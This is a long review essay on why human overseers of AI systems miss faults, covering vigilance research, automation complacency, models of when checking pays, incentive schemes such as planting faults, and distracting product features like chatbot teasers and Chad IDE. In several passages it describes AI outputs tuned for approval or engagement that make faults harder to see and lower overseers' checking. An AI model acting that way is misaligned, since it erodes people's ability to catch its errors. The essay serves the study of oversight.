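Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs are faulty and missing a fault is about 36 times as bad as raising a false alarm. For an overseer with a d′ of 2.5, the best threshold then catches 80% of faults. If the system improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are faulty, and a miss is still 36 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the same overseer catches only about 46% of faults.

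Fewer faults get through in total, about 0.5 per 1,000 outputs compared with 2 before. A lower catch rate on a better system therefore does not always mean worse oversight. It is a problem if the overseer has underestimated how serious a missed fault is, or if the organisation has assumed that a person who once caught 80% of faults will keep doing so.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

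Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many misses of rare targets were slips, because people who nearly always answer "no" get into the habit of answering too quickly. In their 2007 experiment, the drop in detection largely disappeared once people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then offered the same option with harder images resembling X-rayed luggage, but people still missed many of the rare targets. An undo button would probably help an overseer who clicks "approve" too soon, but not one who never saw the fault.

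The effect also occurs among experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when the same cases were read in a set where half were cancers.

When faults are rare, people may need stronger evidence before they report one, which would explain much of the fall in detection. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, people watched rows of six discs for one that was slightly too large. When such discs were more common, people caught a larger share but also raised more false alarms. Earlier experience also matters. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals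 appeared in the test.

### Exhausted, bored or better occupied

Expectations can explain why people become more cautious, but they don't explain why people stop looking. Psychologists have three main explanations for that.

The first explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replace them. Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this view in a 2008 review, which described vigilance as hard and stressful work. As evidence for it, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more when the task was more demanding, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. Monitoring jobs also tend to be stressful, according to Communications of the ACM, and this would be odd if the work were merely easy and dull.

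According to the boredom account, people's minds wander because watching is too undemanding. As a task goes on, people report thinking more about other things, and they do better when experimenters make the task more varied or engaging. Both accounts could be partly right. In one experiment, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but held steady when it was intermediate, although researchers haven't always reproduced this result.

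On the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing, mostly without awareness, what they gain from the task against what they could gain from something else. Their attention moves to whatever seems more worthwhile, even though no mental resource has run out. Rewards improve performance in the middle of a watch, which favours this account, because a reward shouldn't restore resources that have run out. But the improvement is brief, and a defender of the resource account could reply that people keep a reserve and use it only when the reward is good enough.

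These accounts make different predictions about an overseer who has something more rewarding within reach, such as a lively chatbot or a feed of short videos:

- If resources run out, the decline should come even with nothing else to do. The alternative will speed it up if it takes effort, but a few easy minutes away from the task could work as a rest.
- If boredom is the cause, the overseer's mind would have wandered anyway. The alternative may just replace a daydream, and a small amount of it might even keep them alert.
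- If attention follows value, the alternative should draw it away even from an overseer who is fresh and has plenty to do. The more rewarding the alternative, the sooner this should happen, unless catching faults becomes more rewarding too.

The opportunity-cost account is the most worrying for engagement-optimised products. Researchers could test it by telling some overseers that they can switch to a game at any time, then comparing their lapses before they first open it with those of overseers who have no game. The depletion account gives no reason to expect a difference, because nobody has yet spent effort on the game. In Mackworth's experiment, people waiting for a telephone call did worse even though the phone stayed silent for an hour. This looks like an effect of having an alternative available, but they may simply have been listening for the phone. In experiments, giving people a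 second task can help or harm their performance, depending on the task.

### Does the decline happen in real jobs?

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies how people work with technology, argues that the decline comes largely from laboratory conditions. Experimenters make people watch something tedious that they didn't choose to watch, and nothing bad happens if they miss a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of mammogram readers, whose misses could be very serious, that found no fall in sensitivity over time. This is consistent with the misses that Evans and colleagues found, since readers can miss rare cancers at a constant rate from the first image to the last.

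Laboratory tasks may also differ too much from real ones. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as a person working alone, rare signals and a long session, and looked for them in driving experiments. Where the signal and the response were part of normal driving, the tasks had only 36% of the features on average. The experimenters did not report whether another 46% were present, so only about 18% were clearly different.

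Defenders of the laboratory work reply that the problem originally came from a real job. Hemmerich and colleagues also point to similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a recent review of occupational studies in which performance worsened within 5 to 15 minutes in settings including hospitals, nuclear plants and air traffic control. They accept that experience, feedback and task structure can reduce the decline, but argue that motivation can't reliably overcome it.

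Sharpe and colleagues also overstate the evidence when they say that time on task alone explained most of the variance in performance. They base this on effect sizes that often exceeded 0.70. The measure, partial eta squared, leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, which in this kind of study usually includes lasting differences between people. A small but very consistent decline can therefore produce a large value. The studies give good reason to expect a decline at work, but this statistic doesn't measure how many extra faults people miss.

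Sharpe and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because it turns people who used to search for problems into people who wait for a system to make a mistake. The radar observers are a fair comparison for someone who watches an agent run for an hour, but a weaker one for a developer who can pause the agent and read its changes when ready, since people in vigilance experiments do better when they control the pace.

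## Why do people check a system less once it seems reliable?

A developer who controls the pace of a review may still approve an agent's next change unread, because the last fifty were fine.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, leaving the operators to monitor the computer and do the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operators must then check a computer that was installed because it controls the plant better than they do. If it takes more factors into account than they can, and does so faster, they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A developer who skims an agent's summary of changes to 200 files is in the same position.

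Bainbridge also wrote that operators won't monitor automation effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. She gave no experimental evidence that a long good record has this effect. For monitoring in general, she cited Mackworth and concluded that nobody can effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The average decline in such experiments is modest, so her conclusion is overstated.

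Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude, "Oversight degrades the overseer." Bainbridge's own view was narrower. She thought that operators who dealt with frequent alarms would get plenty of practice, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most investment in training. Skills fade more slowly than attention, so an operator can stop watching a plant long before forgetting how to run it.

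### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that people's detection of malfunctions suffers. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

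After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant success rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine had a variable one. Some people in the constant group had a routine that performed consistently poorly, so a high success rate can't be the whole explanation. People may relax when a system's quality stops changing, even if it isn't very good.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This pattern is hard to explain as a vigilance decrement, which should have appeared in that condition too.

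Because of results like these, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency arises when manual tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. On this account, a developer might check an agent well when they have nothing else to do, but might not while they are also answering messages and running three other agents.

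### What people learn from a failure

Seeing a system fail can restore some of the checking. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two out of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

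In the 100-minute main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been given the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% for the warned students and 18% for the trained ones, so one real miss had helped about as much as the training. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the first difference is large.

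For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the training, which had included missed alarms but no wrong diagnoses, made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, people who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a system to doubt. A developer whose agent once deleted the wrong file may watch for deletions but still believe its test reports.

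*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The wrong repairs are consistent with that conclusion, but the missed alarms are not, because training greatly reduced them. A fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, so more checking would not have prevented their error.

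### When a check is worth making

Less checking can also be a sensible decision. Let p be the fault rate that the overseer believes in, h the chance that a check finds a fault if there is one, L the loss when a fault gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

p × h × L > c

Suppose a developer believes that 2% of an agent's changes are faulty. A half-minute check finds half of the faults, and each missed fault takes an hour to repair. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes of repairs, which is more than the 0.5 minutes it takes, so the developer should check. If they believe that only 1% of the changes are faulty, a check saves 0.3 minutes and they should skip it.

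If the true rate is still 2%, the developer who believes it is 1% lets through 20 faults per 1,000 changes instead of 10. The extra faults take up ten hours, but skipping the checks saves eight hours and twenty minutes. Although twice as many faults get through, the developer loses only 100 minutes over the 1,000 changes and will probably never notice.

People can also make a check longer or shorter. Suppose that s minutes of checking find a fault with probability 1 − e^(−αs), so that each extra minute finds less than the one before. The overseer wants to minimise the time spent on checking and repairs, s + p × L × e^(−αs). At the minimum,

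p × e^(−αs) = 1 / (αL)

The left side is the share of all outputs that are faulty and get through. The right side doesn't contain p, so this share stays the same when the AI improves. With the developer's numbers, α is about 1.39 per minute, and the results for an overseer who knows the true fault rate are:

| Fault rate | Best checking time per output | Faulty outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
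| 10% | 1.5 minutes | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.0 minute | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.4 minutes | 1.2% |
| 1% | None | 1.0% |

Cutting the fault rate from 10% to 2% saves this overseer more than a minute per output but makes the finished work no safer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of how much time AI saves, predicts the same pattern for workers who judge the error rate correctly and still have reason to check, and that sources, tests and other aids to checking would reduce both the time spent and the faults that get through. In the formula, doubling α halves the share of faulty outputs that get through.

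### How a pleasing product could lower p

Overseers rarely know the true fault rate, so they estimate it from the faults they have seen. A developer who checks every change and finds half the faults will see a fault in 1% of changes when the true rate is 2%. If nobody discovers the other faults, the developer could reasonably conclude that the true rate is 1% and stop checking. After that they see only the faults that are obvious without checking, and their estimate falls again.

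This could happen with any system, but tuning for approval could make it happen sooner. If training makes faults harder to see, the developer finds fewer of them and lowers their estimate of the fault rate. A confident tone might lower that estimate before the developer sees any work. Faults that are harder to see also make each check less useful. If h falls from 50% to 40%, a check at p = 2% saves only 0.48 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so even a developer who knows the true fault rate should stop checking.

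*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers some evidence that presentation can change how reliable an AI seems. People used the source document, selected passages or an explanation written by a language model to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. Those who saw the explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting the AI's errors. They trusted the explanation no more than others trusted the document or the passages, but they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. One interpretation in the paper is that people inferred the AI was accurate because they had accepted more of its answers. Higher trust could then make them less critical of the next answer. The explanations were not tuned for engagement, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimising for engagement has the same effect.

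Someone who stops checking may also become worse at it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge for themselves by checking, so an assistant that is always right may teach them less than one known to make mistakes.

### When someone else bears the loss

Whether a check is worthwhile under this rule depends on whose loss L measures. If a fault takes an hour to fix, 15 minutes of the developer's time and 45 of a colleague's, a half-minute check at p = 2% saves the developer only 0.15 minutes on average. The developer will skip it, even though it would save the two of them 0.6 minutes. In this example, checking is worthwhile for the developer only if at least 50 of the 60 minutes are their own.

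The law can move the loss from an AI system's errors back to its operator, the person or company that uses it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh model who should pay when a system's false output does harm. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Greater liability won't lead operators to monitor if they believe the system is almost never wrong, or if checks almost never find its errors.

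### Complacency or good sense?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that experiments on complacency had not shown that people were complacent. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything at once, and even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Looking less often at a reliable system may be the best strategy, so to show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people looked with how often they should have.

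*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this test to earlier data from a flight simulation. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which had the lowest. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people with other kinds of automation, as the complacency account would suggest. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

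In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, although this result depends on the model's costs. That is surprising if each check becomes less valuable as faults become rarer, as it does under the checking rule. The result is also a serious problem for the simple account in which people check less as their trust grows.

Bahner and colleagues used a different standard, the set of readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. On average, students looked at about 60% of them. This measures how complete the checks were, but not whether complete checks were worth the time. Until the final fault, the aid had never given these students a wrong diagnosis.

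*Counting the Bandages* raises a similar problem with experiments on AI. Participants with little to lose from a mistake would check little even if they judged the AI's reliability perfectly. The paper suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate, and cites a 2023 experiment in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. These measures would also help in comparing tuned and untuned assistants. If everyone knew the true error rate, and only people with the tuned assistant skipped checks that the stakes justified, a sensible decision to check less would not explain the difference.

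### Why vigilance gets dearer

An employer can try to make checking worthwhile by paying for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled why this gets harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company may respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or dropping human oversight and accepting occasional failures.

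Suppose a worker values the effort of checking an output at 20 cents, and a check finds half the faults. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct output instead. If 2% of the AI's outputs are faulty, a check raises the worker's chance of the bonus by 1 percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.2% are faulty, a check raises that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, and the bonus has to be at least $200. The employer has to pay it on almost every output, because almost every output is correct.

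Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to keep a worker trying grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for a whole batch, still have this problem if they depend only on accuracy. But the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues prove for these schemes grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

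The result also depends on pay never being negative. If 0.2% of the AI's outputs are faulty, an employer who could fine a worker $200 for each faulty output would make checking worthwhile, at an expected cost to the worker of only 20 cents per output. Few employers can impose such fines, but the threat of dismissal may work in a similar way. The paradox therefore seems most serious for casual workers who earn a little for each item and have no long-term job to lose.

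Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying people to catch them. If the employer makes the AI wrong on purpose in 5% of cases, a bonus of $8 for each planted fault caught is enough to justify the 20-cent check, however good the AI otherwise is. The scheme costs the employer about 20 cents per output. Bainbridge, however, thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Yin and colleagues add that planted faults need to resemble natural ones. The life-support experiment supports this, because its students learned to look only for the kind of failure they had met.

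The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the developer's example, checking an agent isn't worthwhile if its 1% fault rate is spread evenly over its work. If the same faults all fall in a known tenth of the work, the fault rate there is 10%, and a half-minute check saves three minutes on average.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

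Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, choosing candidates by mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew how good each candidate really was. One group had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one right about 75% of the time, a third had perfect predictions, and a fourth had no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised on eight applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

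As the checking rule predicts, recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, opened more of the candidate's details and followed the AI's advice less often than those with the 85% AI.

The effect on accuracy is much weaker. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant advantage for the worse AI only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

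Collins also points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters using it would have done best to copy it every time. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that a person who makes the effort always reaches the right decision, but in the experiment, recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More attention helps only when the overseer can tell that the AI is wrong. Some of the recruiters who checked the AI must have changed right answers to wrong ones, and the checking rule doesn't account for that harm.

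The group with the better AI also read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the group with the worse AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the accuracy figures had no effect and that the wording may have mattered. If the wording did matter, praising an AI can reduce checking even when its fault rate stays the same, which is the effect engagement tuning would need to have. A researcher could test this by swapping the descriptions.

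People may also fail to check an AI more closely on the questions it tends to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but produced no clear gain on the others. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted wrong ones more often than not. A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on such questions, so an overseer who relies on the overall figure will check too little where most of the faults are.

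## Do entertaining features distract an overseer or keep them alert?

Overseers who seldom find a reason to check the AI's work have time to spare, and some AI products now offer entertainment to fill it. In most experiments, diversions make people worse at their task. The exceptions mainly involve people who had so little to do that they were nodding off.

### Teasers, pets and Chad IDE

Chatbots often end an answer by offering to do more. In March 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT's offers had begun to sound like clickbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a shaggy haircut called the wolf cut. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make, without saying what it was. On March 16, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". Its examples ranged from "You'll never believe…" to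 the milder "If you want…".

Training may not have caused the teasers. The blog post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports 864 runs on eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. None produced a teaser, and neither did 450 runs of a question about raking a yard that had often drawn teasers from ChatGPT. Several of ChatGPT's models also seem to have started and stopped using teasers at about the same time, which suggests that OpenAI had changed an instruction, although the evidence for the timing is mostly users' tweets. The milder offers are more likely to come from training, because models made them even without a system prompt. GPT-5.4 mini offered extra work in 71% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6%.

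Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has optional animated "pets" that float over whatever the user has open. OpenAI's *Codex app settings* explains that a pet shows a short progress message and whether the agent is running, waiting for input or ready for review. Users can choose from eight built-in pets or generate their own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI introduces AI-generated pets for its Codex app*. The app's profile page also shows the user's streaks and longest task.

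Chad IDE, launched in November 2025 by Clad Labs, a two-person startup backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, went much further. It put TikTok, Instagram, Tinder and the gambling site Stake beside a coding agent in an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which a developer writes code. Bort reports in *Chad* that people thought it was an April Fool's joke. Wilkins reports in *New Development Environment for Programmers Rewards Them With Brainrot* that the investor Jordi Hays called the product itself rage bait.

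Clad Labs' *Chad IDE → the first brainrot IDE* makes a serious argument for putting entertainment in the code editor. A coding agent makes the developer wait one to five minutes at a time, which is too short to start something new and too long to ignore, so developers pick up their phones and often forget to come back. Chad keeps the entertainment in the same window and closes it when there is work to do. Clad Labs says early users saved an average of 15 minutes an hour, but adds that the figure comes from a survey and from watching people work, and is not research. For a developer who waits ten times an hour, this would mean returning 90 seconds sooner each time. That is believable, but the figure doesn't measure how well people reviewed the code when they got back.

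By December 2025 the product was still in beta, with 11,000 people on its waiting list and $30,000 in advertising revenue, according to TBPN Digest's *Richard Wang on Clad Labs' 'Chad IDE'* (2025). Wang, the chief executive, said the gambling feature came from users' requests for something to do while they waited. The company also wanted to earn a commission when a developer chose an advertiser's database service while generating code, which would give it a financial interest in a decision the developer is supposed to make on technical grounds.

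Chad has since become mainly a tool for running several coding agents at once. Huge Magazine's *Clad Labs Built an IDE for People Who Cannot Stop Scrolling* (2026) describes the entertainment as one feature among several, with achievements and leaderboards for using it. The magazine guesses that developers wanted the agents more than the videos. Y Combinator's *Clad Labs* page still lists the company as active and calls the product "the brainrot ide". The shift to running several agents may matter more for oversight than the gambling did, because a developer who starts another agent during each wait comes back to more work to check.

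### What a buzzing phone does

The best-known experiment on notifications is *The attentional cost of receiving a cell phone notification* (2015), by Cary Stothart, Ainsley Mitchum and Courtney Yehnert. They asked 166 students to press a key whenever a digit other than 3 appeared on a screen. During the task, the researchers called or texted some students, who didn't know the calls and texts were part of the experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're A Distracted Driver Even When You Ignore That Text*. Wrong presses rose by 28% among students who received calls and by 7% among those who received nothing, according to health enews' *Even a missed call can be distracting*. Texts also increased errors.

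This task is somewhat like approving permission prompts, because the right response is nearly always to press, and the mistake that matters is pressing out of habit when an exception appears. The students did worse even when they didn't touch their phones, so the alert itself, or the thoughts it set off, must have been enough to distract them.

Notification sounds seem to distract people more than other sounds do. Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *The hidden cost of a smartphone*, played either notification sounds or control sounds while people looked for target letters. People responded more slowly when they heard the notification sounds.

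Each disruption lasts about seven seconds, according to Dolan (2026) in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*. Dolan also reports that the number of notifications people receive, and how often they check their phones, predict the disruption better than total screen time. Twenty notifications an hour would disrupt about 140 seconds, or 4% of the hour. This could be serious for a radar observer whose signal is brief, but less so for a code reviewer, because a faulty line stays on the screen until someone reads it. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* cites a study in which 221 students reported more inattention with their alerts on than off. The students knew which condition they were in, so some may have reported what they expected to feel.

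### A phone that stays silent

Chad's feed would be a temptation even when it was closed. Adrian Ward and colleagues tested a similar situation in *Brain Drain* (2017) by having people leave their silenced phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. Those with the phone on the desk did worse on tests of working memory and reasoning than those with it in another room. *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* (Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg, 2023) found a similar effect on a concentration test among people aged 20 to 34.

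Ruiz Pardo and Minda repeated part of Ward's work in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (2022) and didn't find the effect. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes the later studies as mixed. Some confirm the harm, others find no effect or give inconsistent results, and one suggests that a phone can help in some contexts.

The phone studies come closest to testing the opportunity-cost account's prediction about unused alternatives, and they support it only weakly. Their tests were also short, so they could have missed a temptation that grows over a two-hour watch.

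### Losing one's place

Interruptions can also cause mistakes in the work that follows them. Erik Altmann and colleagues had people carry out a sequence of steps from memory and sometimes made them stop to type two letters, which took 2.8 seconds. These interruptions doubled the rate of sequence errors (Medical Xpress, 2013), and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it (Patient Safety Solutions, *Distractions in the OR*, 2015). The shorter interruption lasted no longer than a normal step in the task, so Altmann attributes the errors to the shift of attention rather than the lost time.

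This is evidence against the claim that Chad solves the problem of context switching. Keeping the entertainment in the editor means the developer doesn't have to pick up a phone, but they still have to shift attention from the program to a video and back. Altmann's participants made more mistakes after an interruption that only required typing two letters.

People who leave a task can be slow to return to it. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged the computer use of Microsoft employees. After an alert drew people away, they spent nearly 10 minutes on the diversion, then another 10 to 15 minutes before they settled back into focused work on the original task. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber found that programmers began editing within a minute in only about 10% of 10,000 recorded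 sessions. Some of the delay may have been useful, because programmers often had to reread code to recover their train of thought.

Unlike Altmann's participants, a developer who returns to an agent's work has the changes on the screen. But the developer may have forgotten the detail that would make a change look wrong, such as having asked for read-only access.

### Bored operators who did well

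Mary Cummings and colleagues studied the opposite problem, boredom, in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants spent four hours supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles. The software did most of the planning, and the operators had to step in only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the session and found it harder to stay focused as time went on.

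The best performer was at least partly attentive to the task for most of the session. The second best scored only 1% lower but was distracted almost a third of the time. He kept switching between the vehicles and his diversions, and gave the vehicles enough attention to help the software when necessary. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction in very quiet jobs by switching efficiently.

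The experiment shows that operators can score well without constant attention when a problem can wait until they next look. The system also prompted operators about some events in the simulation, which makes it easier to look away safely. The experiment doesn't show that distraction improved anyone's score, because nobody assigned people to be distracted, and the second-best operator might have done just as well, or better, without diversions.

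A short diversion might refresh people. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found that vigilance did not decline in a group that briefly switched to a memory task twice during a long period of monitoring. William Helton and Paul Russell tested the idea in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012) and did not find the same benefit.

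### Quizzes, videos and conversation in driving simulators

Studies of simulated automated driving provide the best evidence that entertainment keeps people awake. In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving* (2015), David Miller and colleagues compared supervising the car with reading or watching videos on a tablet. Of the 48 participants, 27% showed signs of drowsiness when they supervised the car, compared with 6% when they used the tablet. Their reaction times to a hazard after taking back control did not differ significantly between the two activities. In *The interaction between highly automated driving and the development of drowsiness* (2015), Nadja Schömig and colleagues also found that drivers of an automated car were less drowsy when they had a quiz to do than when they had nothing else to do.

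But the car in Miller's experiment alerted people when they had to take over and gave them five seconds to do so. The experiment therefore tested whether people could respond to a handover, but a supervisor also has to notice failures without an alert. Someone watching a film might respond well to an alert and still miss a failure that the car hasn't announced.

Conversation has the advantage of leaving the eyes free. In *Potential Benefits and Costs of Concurrent Task Engagement to Maintain Vigilance* (2011), Paul Atchley and Mark Chan gave drivers a verbal task during a monotonous simulated drive. Drivers who began the task late in the drive, when vigilance was lowest, kept better control of the car. But they were steering, so the result may not apply to someone who only watches.

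Dyani Saxby, Gerald Matthews and Catherine Neubauer got a more discouraging result in *The relationship between cell phone use and management of driver fatigue: It's complicated* (2017). They disengaged drivers with a period of full automation, then gave them back control and started a conversation. Automation had slowed the drivers' responses to an emergency, and the conversation didn't restore their speed. So an overseer who feels livelier while chatting may still react late.

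### Making the monitoring itself more interesting

Designers could avoid this competition for attention by making the monitoring task itself more interesting. Vlad Pop and colleagues did this with a simulated air traffic task in *Using Engagement to Negate Vigilance Decrements in the NextGen Environment* (2012). Participants watched for failures in automation that detects conflicts between aircraft. They got worse at detecting failures over time in the ordinary version, but not in a version that required them to engage more with the traffic.

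A more exciting display isn't always enough to keep an overseer alert. For *Vigilance on the move* (2014), James Szalma and colleagues built a vigilance task inside a first-person video game. People still found it stressful, and whether their performance declined depended on how the experimenters set up the task. This suggests that the thinking a task demands helps more than its resemblance to a game. A designer might have a coding agent ask the developer to predict what a change will do before showing the result, so that the interesting part of the work is also a check on the agent.

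### When a diversion helps

How busy people were explains much of the disagreement. Stothart's students had to respond to a steady stream of digits and Altmann's participants had to remember their place in the task, so a diversion took attention they needed. Cummings's operators could go half an hour without having to do anything.

Suppose an overseer watches for faults that appear only briefly, and is awake enough to notice one for a share *a* of the time. A game raises this share to *b* but takes up a share *g* of the overseer's attention. It helps only if

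b × (1 − g) > a

The same entertaining feature could help an overseer at the end of a quiet night shift and do harm at the start of a busy morning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a game takes 30% of an overseer's attention but keeps them alert 95% of the time. They will then be both alert and watching about 67% of the time. That is an improvement for a drowsy overseer who would otherwise be alert 60% of the time, but a loss for one who would otherwise be alert 90% of the time.

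The value of *g* depends partly on which sense the diversion uses. An overseer can listen to a podcast while looking at a log, but can't read two screens at once. But even a diversion that uses a different sense takes some attention away from the log. David Strayer, Frank Drews and William Johnston found in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving* (2003) that drivers on a hands-free phone were worse at remembering objects they had looked at directly.

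It also matters whether people can drop the diversion at once. In *Passenger and Cell Phone Conversations in Simulated Driving* (2008), Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer found that drivers talking to a passenger were much better at taking the correct exit than drivers talking on a phone. Passengers could see the road, and the conversation adapted to the traffic. A product that detects when its agent needs attention could pause the entertainment in a similar way, but the entertainment would keep playing through any defect the product missed.

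Some diversions also reward people for staying. *Emotion-related impulsivity moderates the cognitive interference effect of smartphone availability* cites earlier studies in which more attractive phone content, such as images instead of text, was more distracting. Forcing the content closed may not end the distraction. In *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009), Sophie Leroy found that people had trouble moving their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. If Chad closes a video partway through, the developer may still be thinking about how the video ends when they begin the review.

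Here is how the features compare:

| Feature | Competes for the eyes? | Easy to drop at once? | Rewards staying? | Is the overseer underloaded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser at the end of an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withholding something | Usually not, as there is an answer to check |
| Codex pet | A little | Yes | Very little | Often, during a long run |
| Short videos in Chad IDE | Yes | The product closes them | Yes | Often, during a wait |
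| Gambling in Chad IDE | Yes | Not in the middle of a bet | Strongly | Often, during a wait |

The teaser takes up the least time, but it invites users to ask for another answer when they should be checking the one they just received. It can't keep anyone awake during a dull watch, because it appears only when there is something new to read. Nobody seems to have measured whether teasers reduce checking, but an experimenter could do so by planting errors in a set of answers and adding teasers to half of them.

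The pet is the least likely to distract and could be useful. It shows a developer who is working in another app that the agent is waiting, which should reduce the late returns that Clad Labs worries about. However, it shows only whether the agent is running, so a developer who glances at it instead of the log is less likely to notice that the agent is deleting the wrong files. The streaks on the profile page reward people for coming back, so they don't distract from a review in progress, though they might encourage someone to start work that they have no time to check.

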